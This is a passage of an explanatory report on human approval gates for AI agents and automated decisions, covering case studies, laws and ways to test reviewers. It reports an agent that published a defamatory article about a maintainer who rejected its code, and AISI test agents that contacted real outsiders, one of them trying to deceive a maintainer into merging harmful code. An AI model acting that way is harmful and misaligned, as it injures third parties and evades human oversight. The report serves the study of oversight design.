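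The rule may also encourage contributors to hide their use of AI, because it is easiest to apply to those who disclose it. One of the emails Schneier published contains a similar complaint about websites that block agents whether or not the agents identify themselves.

Some participants worried that the policy would also block useful automation, and asked for a defined way to grant exceptions. Others replied that maintainers needed immediate relief from poor contributions and could amend the rules later. LLVM has since allowed one exception, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain some of LLVM's build files. So the worry had some basis, but the project could address it without delaying the rule.

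### A refusal, and an attack on the reviewer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The project required a person who understood each new piece of code, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched the internet for his personal information and published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts.

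Shambaugh explains in a follow-up that he had set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. No beginner learns from such a task if an agent does it, so the refusal wasn't a judgement on the code. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, which weakens the case for calling the refusal a false stop, even for someone who thinks that maintainers should judge code only on its merits.

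Matplotlib's gate worked, but the agent could publish anything on its own website. To protect Shambaugh, someone would have needed to read the article before it went online and compare its claims with the discussion of the code. Correcting it afterwards could not fully repair the damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article instead of his account or the full discussion.

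The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his account. He said he gave the agent very little guidance and neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. He had given the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. After the article appeared, he let the agent run for six more days.

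If the operator is telling the truth, he could have read the 1,100-word article in about five minutes. But someone who lets an agent keep running after it has publicly attacked a stranger might also have approved the attack. Even an attentive operator has less reason than the victim to check whether the claims are true. Because the operator was anonymous, Shambaugh had nobody to hold accountable while the article was spreading.

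The dispute also led to a second unchecked publication, an article about it on the news site Ars Technica that attributed several statements to Shambaugh. Shambaugh said he had never made them, and the site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. They sounded like him, so an editor would have had no reason to doubt them from the article alone. Searching his blog post for each quotation before publication would have revealed the problem within minutes.

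Matplotlib now bars agents and bots from interacting directly with the project. It also rejects low-value contributions that appear to be AI-generated, citing its developers' limited capacity. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another popular Python library, likewise requires a person to check and submit generated code. Neither policy can stop an agent from publishing an attack elsewhere.

### The maintainer who refused harmful code

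A maintainer's review can also protect everyone who uses the software. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI (2026) counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised that the code was harmful and rejected it.

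Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what attackers could do with the models. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI isn't sure how far the agent treated the situation as real. As far as AISI knows, the incident caused no real-world harm.

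The maintainer became a safeguard for a government experiment without agreeing to it. The review came soon enough to protect the software's users, but it still took up the maintainer's time. It could stop the attack because a maintainer can examine the code itself, whatever the person or agent submitting it claims. An approval prompt that showed only the agent's description of its change would have hidden the code the reviewer needed to see.

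AISI could have caught the problem earlier with a check where the agents' actions left its own systems. According to AISI's report, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th and contained the incident within about an hour, but by then the agents had been contacting outsiders for up to three days.

Asking a person to approve every web page an agent opens would produce far too many prompts. A gate could instead let agents read most pages but stop them before they post or send anything. The reviewer would need to see the exact content, who would receive it and whether the recipient was part of the test. AISI plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block unsanctioned activity sooner, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026).

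The public knows about this maintainer's refusal only because AISI investigated its own failure and published what it found. Maintainers who reject harmful code usually leave behind only a closed request. Gates that work therefore rarely become known cases, while a famous programmer's angry post spreads widely. Like the accident reports on coding agents, these cases show how a gate can fail or succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

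Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of AISI's runs. Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, or about 0.002%, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The two figures count different events under different conditions. Neither measures how often an ordinary company's agent causes trouble, or what share of harmful contributions maintainers catch.

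### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

In the cases so far, nobody checked the action before it reached an outsider. The American health insurer Cigna did have a doctor sign off before it refused to pay certain claims. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews, that Cigna's doctors had signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

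Cigna's PXDX system compares each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. If the claim is for something not on the list, the system marks it for refusal. Former employees said company doctors then signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay claims for certain routine screenings faster, and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether a patient receives care. After publication, Cigna added that it had passed any savings on to its clients, ProPublica reported in a follow-up.

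Cigna insured Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a \$350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his record and found the test justified. The relevant evidence was in his file, and a useful gate would have shown it to the first Cigna doctor before the refusal went out.

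Patients could appeal, but an appeal came after the harm and left the work to the patient. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. If patients with valid claims appealed at the same rate as everyone else, appeals could correct at most one wrongful refusal in twenty. A congressional committee noted that about 80% of appealed refusals in a different Cigna product, its Medicare Advantage plans, were overturned. That suggests a problem, but far fewer than 80% of all refusals may have been wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

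Thoroughly reviewing 300,000 refusals, at five minutes per file, would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would add needless expense and that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list is accurate, a doctor's signature neither improves it nor protects patients, and the letter misleads them by suggesting that a doctor has considered their case.

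Under the old procedure, a nurse and a doctor had to process each refusal, at a cost of up to a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense for Cigna to pay for cheap tests than to refuse them. The requirement for a real review therefore also protected patients whose claims were never reviewed. That protection disappeared once a doctor could refuse claims in bulk, even though a doctor still signed each letter.

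Cigna had been paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. In an internal presentation, it estimated that adding the test to the list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about \$2.4 million, or roughly \$135 per refusal. It also acknowledged that this would create a "negative customer experience", and then added the test. Some of the refused tests may have been unnecessary, but nobody signing refusals in a batch could have known which.

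Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, and the next section covers what the law counts as meaningful review. The signatures were also a poor use of the doctors' time for finding wrongful refusals. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 signatures took 100 hours. In that time, doctors could have read 400 randomly chosen files for fifteen minutes each. If 10% of all refusals were wrong, the estimate from that sample would very probably have fallen between 7% and 13%. This wouldn't have directly helped patients outside the sample, but it would have given Cigna a reason to correct its list and reopen the claims it had refused.

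## Rules: what laws, standards and companies ask of a human check

A written rule is poor evidence that a gate works, as Cigna's signatures show, but it is better evidence of what the gate is meant to do. Nobody can tell whether a gate is failing without knowing its purpose. Legislators mostly want people affected by a decision to be able to reach someone who can change it. People who write technical standards for agents mostly want to save reviewers' attention for the worst mistakes.

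### The right to a decision by a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a loan or a job usually qualifies. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

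The article therefore involves two human checks. The first is a review gate, where a person reviews each case before the decision is made. If she really takes part, the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The second comes after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for it.

Under Article 22, an organisation that has a person check each decision before it is made doesn't have to offer a human review when an applicant contests it. This gives organisations a reason to have someone sign every decision without reviewing it. If courts accepted that signature as human involvement, applicants would lose their right to contest the result.

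Guidelines issued by Europe's data protection authorities in 2018 require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file would be hard to defend by this standard.

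### When the lender follows the score

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method only in outline. It argued that it merely supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a low score. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that only SCHUFA understood.

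Whether a decision is automated therefore depends on how far the algorithm's output determines the outcome, not just on whether a person is involved afterwards. Frequent agreement with the algorithm is a clue but, like the approval rate, it isn't proof, because a loan officer whose decisions match the score in 99% of cases might have checked every file and agreed. A lender could find out more by giving its officers some test files in which sound applicants have lowered scores, since officers who refuse those applicants are following the score.

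### Why a person can matter even if she catches little

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

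The Act also relaxes the old restriction by letting organisations make most significant decisions automatically, though strict limits remain for those based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide a person who can intervene. A British company therefore has less reason to keep a token reviewer, because it can automate openly as long as someone answers challenges.

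Whether applicants gain from this depends on how many of them use their right to challenge a refusal. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people. A reviewer who checks every file and catches 10% of the mistakes saves ten of them. If the lender drops that review and 40 of the 100 challenge their refusals, a reviewer who corrects 70% of those saves 28. But if only five challenge, the rate Cigna expected for its refusals, she can save five at most.

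Someone who hears a challenge also has evidence that the first reviewer lacked. The applicant can explain, for example, that the unpaid debt belongs to another person with the same name. Even a careful reviewer would probably have missed this before the refusal, because nothing in the file showed it.

This is why a legally required human check can have a purpose despite a low catch rate. It gives the affected person someone who can listen to an objection and reverse the decision. One would judge such a check by how many people know they can object, how long they wait for an answer, and how often valid objections succeed. This purpose requires only that people can reach someone with authority. It doesn't justify a signature on every refusal, and the check fails if the second person merely repeats the first decision, as when another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of Nick van Terheyden's blood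 test.

Article 22 doesn't protect the 300 bookkeepers, because an unwanted email hardly affects anyone as much as losing a loan. The GDPR lets people object to direct marketing, but a bookkeeper who has never heard of the company can use that right only after the first email arrives. Many countries also restrict unsolicited marketing emails, but they usually don't require a person to check them.

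### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants, to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, that person must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias.

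The overseer needs power as well as understanding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) emphasise two of the article's requirements in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar. The organisation using the system has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

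The Act sets these conditions for a good check but no minimum catch rate. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still accept nearly everything. Having the power to stop something also doesn't mean a reviewer will use it. In the experiments described earlier, people who could have refused a dangerous command usually approved it.

Article 14 is strictest on remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check helps less if both people make the same mistake, which may well happen because a lookalike who fools one can fool the other. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate.

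None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, nobody can measure how well Article 14 works in practice.

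### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) doubts that such rules help at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies therefore legitimise bad systems. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who oversees it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

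Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then get to review and approve the justification.

The evidence for his first step is mixed. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, but the people who answered every prompt in Yan's experiment blocked most of the overreach, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on how an organisation sets up the job. In Michigan's MIDAS system, reviewers probably prevented many false charges, but they also gave human approval to a process that was still wrong in nearly half of its cases.

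The second step is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without an oversight rule. If the rule led the agency to accept a system it would otherwise have rejected, Green is right that the rule did harm. If the agency would have bought the system anyway and run it with no human involved, removing the rule would have made things worse. Green's examples show agencies and legislators using oversight as a justification, but not how often it changed their decisions.

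Crootof and colleagues reply that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A judge who hears an appeal is useful even if she would have missed the same mistake in a pile of routine files. But this view would require legislators to state which role they want the person to play.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux starts from the view that overseers are unreliable. He separates people who take part in making a decision from people who correct it afterwards, because the two need different support. He then draws on democratic theory, in which institutions guard against officials' failures by limiting their terms, requiring them to give reasons and letting others review them. At a review gate, this would mean rotating reviewers and checking their work as well as the machine's.

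Green's demand for evidence is compatible with both replies. An agency could run seeded tests before it relies on a reviewer, and could still offer people a hearing if she failed the tests. His criticism applies most strongly where an organisation uses the reviewer to justify deploying a risky system but has never measured what she catches.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Standards for AI agents are based on the premise that human attention is limited. Bengio and colleagues write that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer sequences of them. They would instead have people decide at defined points, chosen by each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

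Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, turns this into a procedure. Under AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a developer sorts an agent's actions into three tiers:

- autonomous actions, which are low-risk and reversible, and run without anyone being told
- notify actions, which are medium-risk and go ahead while the operator is made aware of them
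- approve actions, which are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person

Software outside the agent enforces the tiers before an action runs, so the agent can't override them. An automatic filter removes clear violations first, leaving ambiguous cases for people. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. AWS sells tools for all of this, but the design doesn't depend on them.

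If an action could hurt a third party, the workflow has to refuse it by default, because otherwise it could go ahead when the reviewer is too busy to check it. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning to help them decide quickly, but this could prime them to agree unless they look at the action and its recipients first.

The notify tier has the same limits as any review after the action. It suits a change to a help page, which can be reversed, but a notification about a sent email comes too late to stop it.

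### The email test

An email is a good test of these tiers, because it is technically tiny, nobody can unsend it, and it may land on a stranger. Here is how some of the bookkeeping agent's actions would fare:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Tier | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code on a test copy | Yes | Autonomous | Nobody |
| Rewording the company's help page | Yes | Autonomous or notify | Customers, briefly |
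| Deleting the owner's old notes | No | Approve | The owner |
| Answering a customer's question by email | No | Approve | One person who asked |
| Emailing 300 strangers | No | Approve | 300 people who didn't ask |

Read literally, the AWS definitions pass the test because they require approval for the mass email, which is irreversible. But they also require approval for every other email, including a two-line answer to a customer. If the agent answers 50 customers a day, the owner gets 50 approval requests that protect almost nobody, and the request about the 300 strangers is mixed in with them. She would soon be tempted to move email to a lower tier, and this would look reasonable because one message has so little impact.

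The tiers fall short partly because they classify one action at a time. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that actions can be safe individually but dangerous together, and proposes limits that no single approval can lift, such as caps on how often an agent uses a service. A cap of five new recipients a day would let ordinary correspondence through and stop the campaign. The paper also warns against making the categories so fine that they become a burden to maintain.

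Singapore's government framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and anything beyond boundaries the user has set. Emailing 300 strangers is outlier behaviour for an agent that normally writes to customers, but not for one built to send cold emails.

OpenAI's browsing agent Operator had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise actively while the agent worked on sensitive sites such as email. This puts a person in front of the screen at the right moment, but she is there on her own behalf and will more easily notice the agent opening her private messages than wasting a stranger's time.

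Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works for code, where tests and users reveal many of the faults, but it works badly for unsolicited email, because most annoyed recipients say nothing. The AI Village agents had sent messages for days before anyone complained, so they would have gained more freedom each day if reliability had been judged by complaints. More broadly, the companion report acknowledges that even an organisation that follows all ten of its principles may leave risks to people uninvolved in an agent's operation, and it recommends more research on those risks.

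### OpenAI's team stops waiting

Some companies have gone further and dropped most human gates on code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review of a change is optional. Agents review each other's work, and Codex often merges its own changes.

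Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and has grown to seven engineers, which comes to about 25 a day. The pull requests average nearly 700 lines each, so a reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need about 41 hours to read one day's changes, almost three-quarters of the whole team's working time that day.

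The team replaced human review with other checks. Automated rules reject code that breaks the product's structure, and the error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Codex can start its own copy of the product, reproduce a bug and record a video of the fix. Background agents look for untidy code, which the engineers used to clean up by hand every Friday. Codex passes a problem to a person only when the problem requires judgement.

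Lopopolo writes that the policy would be irresponsible where output is low, that it relies on heavy investment in this particular codebase, and that nobody knows how such a system will hold up over years. He doesn't report how many faults reached users. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website about Lopopolo's post, argues that a good setup should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

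The condition about output should also account for who could be harmed by a bad change. When output is high, waiting for review delays more work. High output may also bring repairs sooner, but that doesn't help someone whose data has already leaked. OpenAI's product had hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers, so most of the people exposed to a bad change were colleagues of those who had let it through.

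### What Amazon did after its outages

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). The Financial Times reported that an internal document had first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. The newspaper also claimed, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

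In its statement, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says one of the incidents happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for such changes.

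Other internal documents suggest that Amazon did slow some changes down. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a Business Insider report in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The policy covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that these include ordering and payments.

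Both accounts could be largely true if the extra checks applied to every change in these systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon could then deny having a special rule for AI while still making engineers wait. The reported sign-off rule is still disputed, so it is weak evidence of what Amazon requires.

Requiring review for changes to important systems would also make more sense than requiring it for AI-written code. In the incident Amazon describes, AI wrote no code, so a check on AI-written code would have missed it. Engineers could also avoid such a check by not mentioning that they used AI. A check on every change to the payment system covers both cases, and a senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date.

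Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a brief interruption to an AWS cost-tracking service in December 2025. The Financial Times had linked the interruption to an AI tool, but Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role and said the same mistake could happen with or without AI. The new review requirement applies regardless of who or what makes the change.

### When each policy makes sense

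The two companies' situations differ mainly in what a bad change costs before someone repairs it. Let $R$ be the cost of the repair, $h$ the harm per hour until then and $t$ the number of hours. The loss from a fault that gets through is

$$L = R + ht.$$

"Corrections are cheap" describes only $R$. Suppose 1 change in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer catches 40% of these faults, and reviewing and waiting cost \$100 per change. Review then pays if a fault costs more than \$50,000. If a fault in an internal tool takes \$500 to repair and causes two hours of trouble at \$200 an hour, the loss is \$900, and review prevents \$1.80 of harm for every \$100 it costs. If a fault costs a shop \$100,000 an hour for six hours, review prevents about \$1,200 of harm for every \$100 it costs.

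Merging without human review is therefore reasonable when someone will notice a fault quickly and can fully reverse it, and when it will affect few outsiders before then. The same team would need human review before a change that deletes customers' records, however fast its agents write code. Requiring a senior engineer's approval makes sense for a live system that many people depend on, if she understands the system and has time to read the change. Otherwise, her approval could work like the distant approval boards that DORA found to be slow and no safer. A 90-day limit helps because it sets a date for the company to review what the extra checks caught.

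The owner of the bookkeeping program could use parts of both approaches by letting the agent merge code freely into a test version and reviewing each release to customers. But OpenAI and Amazon had reasons to care about failures, because OpenAI's staff used the product and Amazon loses sales when its checkout is down. The owner has little such reason to care about failures in the 300 emails, much like the careless contributors LLVM wrote its rule for.

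## How to classify a given gate and decide what to do with it

The people whom the email gate could protect never appear in the owner's records, so a procedure for judging gates has to start with the harm a gate could prevent rather than with its log. The steps that take only minutes come first, because a gate that fails one of them needs repair or removal before anyone spends weeks measuring its reviewer's attention.

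### Name the harm and who bears it

The first step is to write down who could get hurt at this point, how, and how the gate would prevent it. For the mailing, this might be "300 bookkeepers each lose two minutes on an offer they don't want, unless the owner looks at the list of recipients and cancels". "Something might go wrong" isn't useful, because no evidence could count against it. One prompt may need several such sentences. For example, a command that exports the customer list could expose clients' bank details or merely overwrite last week's export, and the reviewer may be good at spotting only one of these.

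If removing a gate could hurt only the people who run the workflow, they can choose whether to keep it.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm, and judgements about that vary. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use by how fully their effects can be undone. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original ones. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might already have seen the change. The written description should include those assumptions too.

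### Check that a refusal stops the action

A gate has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. If the owner's approval prompt appears after the agent has sent a trial batch of ten emails, it can't protect those ten recipients.

A refusal also has to stop the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building an approval queue for decisions that an agent was not allowed to make alone. The queue failed Jarmak's own audit because some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation that the gate was supposed to enforce. The system could report that an approval step existed while actions bypassed it. Another of Jarmak's gates was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it blocked nothing when one program wasn't installed.

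These cases don't show how often gates fail in this way, but testing for it takes little effort. Jarmak recommends working in an isolated copy, so that a failed test does no damage. The tester rejects an action and then checks whether it happened anyway, without relying on what the gate reports. The tester does the same after editing a request, cancelling it or leaving it unanswered. The next steps are to switch off each component the gate depends on and look for other routes to the same result. If the agent can change an action after approval, it should have to ask again. The bookkeeping company's owner could do much of this in half an hour by rejecting a test email to her own address and checking her inbox.

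### Check that the reviewer is able to refuse

Jarmak takes four conditions for effective oversight from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the evidence she needs, be free to decide, and intend to do the job. Nobody has validated the framework empirically, but its conditions suggest simple tests.

You can test whether a reviewer has the information and skill she needs by showing her a few past requests exactly as they appeared on her screen. Ask her what each would have changed, whom it would have affected and how to reverse it. If she can't answer, you can give the same requests to someone who knows the system well. If the expert can't answer either, the screen doesn't show enough information.

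If it takes an owner three minutes to understand each command, sixty commands take three hours. If she has only half an hour, she can review ten of them, so the gate can't work as intended, however conscientious she is.

One way to test a reviewer's authority is to find out when someone last refused a request and what happened next. A reviewer whose manager overruled her and complained about the delay has learned to approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approval. The owner hopes the mailing will bring in customers, so a bookkeeper she knows might judge it better than she can.

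### What the log can and can't show

If the gate passes these tests, the log may show whether the reviewer pays attention. The approval rate only puts an upper limit on the catch rate, and relying on it is most harmful when deciding which gates to drop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if users always approve a type of action, the system might stop asking about it. This makes sense if the action is harmless, but the system would also stop asking if a reviewer approved everything without reading the prompts. The guide also lists sending email among the actions that an agent can take first and report afterwards, on the grounds that the user can undo them, so an agent built this way could email all 300 bookkeepers without asking.

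Review time is more informative when compared with the complexity of the item. Mitchell and colleagues would look for review times that don't rise as the agent's work gets more complex, or that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Both patterns can have innocent causes, since practice makes people faster and a change that looks complex may consist mostly of generated files. Review time is most useful for showing that nobody did the check. If a reviewer approves a list of 300 recipients in nine seconds, they can't have read it, but a logged time of twenty minutes doesn't show that they did.

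Edits and rejections are evidence that the reviewer does something. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) look for evidence that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. They don't accept a setting that requires approval as proof that people control an agent. If the log contains only reflexive approvals, they classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when it is unsure.

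But a reviewer can edit commas and reject good work. Jarmak describes the opposite case, in which a reviewer corrects the date range or target of every database query before approving it. Her approval rate is 100%, but without her the agent would have made a serious mistake each time. The log therefore needs to record what she changed. Even then, a fall in edits could mean that the reviewer is tired or that the agent has improved.

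A count of reversals after release misses any harm that nobody can reverse. Nobody can recall a sent email, for example, so the count will be zero no matter how many people the emails annoyed.

Someone could look for misses directly by carefully rechecking a random sample of approved items. This works well where faults are common. But if 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful items, so rechecking it would provide almost no information about how well the reviewer catches them.

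### Plant faults and count the catches

A seeded test avoids this problem by supplying the faults. The other owner of the bookkeeping company could write items that would cause the named harm and slip them among the real requests at random times over several weeks. A later block has to stop any that the reviewer approves. The reviewer should know that tests happen, but not when. The tester also counts how many harmless items the reviewer blocks, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

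The result depends heavily on how obvious the faults are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. At a gate where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer with these rates would block about 227 harmless items for each harmful one.

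Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The first set of errors was too easy to show which systems were better, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important text. The best system then caught 71 errors. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. If the owner's test contains only dangerous commands and wrong addresses, it won't show whether she would notice a missing unsubscribe link in a mailing.

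Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Hsu and colleagues also leave open whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. A measured catch rate therefore applies to the kinds of fault in the test, and extending it to other kinds is a guess.

If the tests are frequent, the catch rate on ordinary days may also be lower than the measured one, as the visual-search studies suggest.

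### How much forty planted faults can show

Suppose the owner catches 6 of 40 planted commands, a catch rate of 15%. Her true catch rate could be quite different, because 40 is a small number. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, Wilson's, is

$$\frac{\hat d + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured catch rate, $n$ is the number of planted items and $z$ is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 7% to 29%. In the earlier cost example, the gate paid for itself if the reviewer caught more than 10% of harmful commands, so this test doesn't settle whether to keep it.

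Catching 60 of 400 planted commands would give the same 15% rate with an interval of about 12% to 19%, which would settle the question. But if the owner reviews 60 commands a day and one in 50 is planted, a test with 40 planted commands takes about 33 working days, and one with 400 takes more than a year.

A small test can be enough if the result is extreme. A reviewer who catches 10% of dangerous commands has only a 1.5% chance of missing 40 in a row, so if the owner misses all 40, she can be fairly confident that she catches too few to justify the review. If she catches 20, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is about 35% to 65%, well above the break-even rate.

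Measuring the marginal catch takes more planning. Suppose the company's automatic check stops 34 of the 40 planted commands, and the owner catches one of the other six. Her catch rate on commands the automatic check misses could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It is more efficient to try many faults on the automatic check first and plant only those it lets through.

A check that catches fewer errors can still be worth keeping if it catches ones that other checks miss. In Litvak's test, the best model caught 71 errors and a commercial tool called Refine.ink caught 57, but Refine.ink caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. All the systems together caught 93. Refine.ink cost almost \$9 per error caught, compared with about four cents for the best model, so whether it is worth adding depends on how much harm a missed error does.

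The results also affect the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for someone who misses planted faults, but warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards against punitive use. If a reviewer can lose her bonus for missing a fault, she has a reason to reject anything doubtful, and the resulting false stops will delay other people's work.

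### Protection without catches

A reviewer who fails the test may still be useful because the review creates a pause. If people withdrew or corrected some past items because of something they learned while those items were waiting, the pause helped, and a waiting period without a reviewer might do the same job.

You can easily check accountability from the outside by giving a friend one of the company's published pages and asking her to find out who is responsible for it and get an error corrected. The check passes if she succeeds and the person she reaches could have stopped the page from being published. Jarmak advises organisations either to give accountable people real control or to move the responsibility to whoever already has control.

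A gate's deterrent effect does not show up in the log. You can find it by removing the gate for some items and seeing whether the work gets worse.

### Remove the gate for some items

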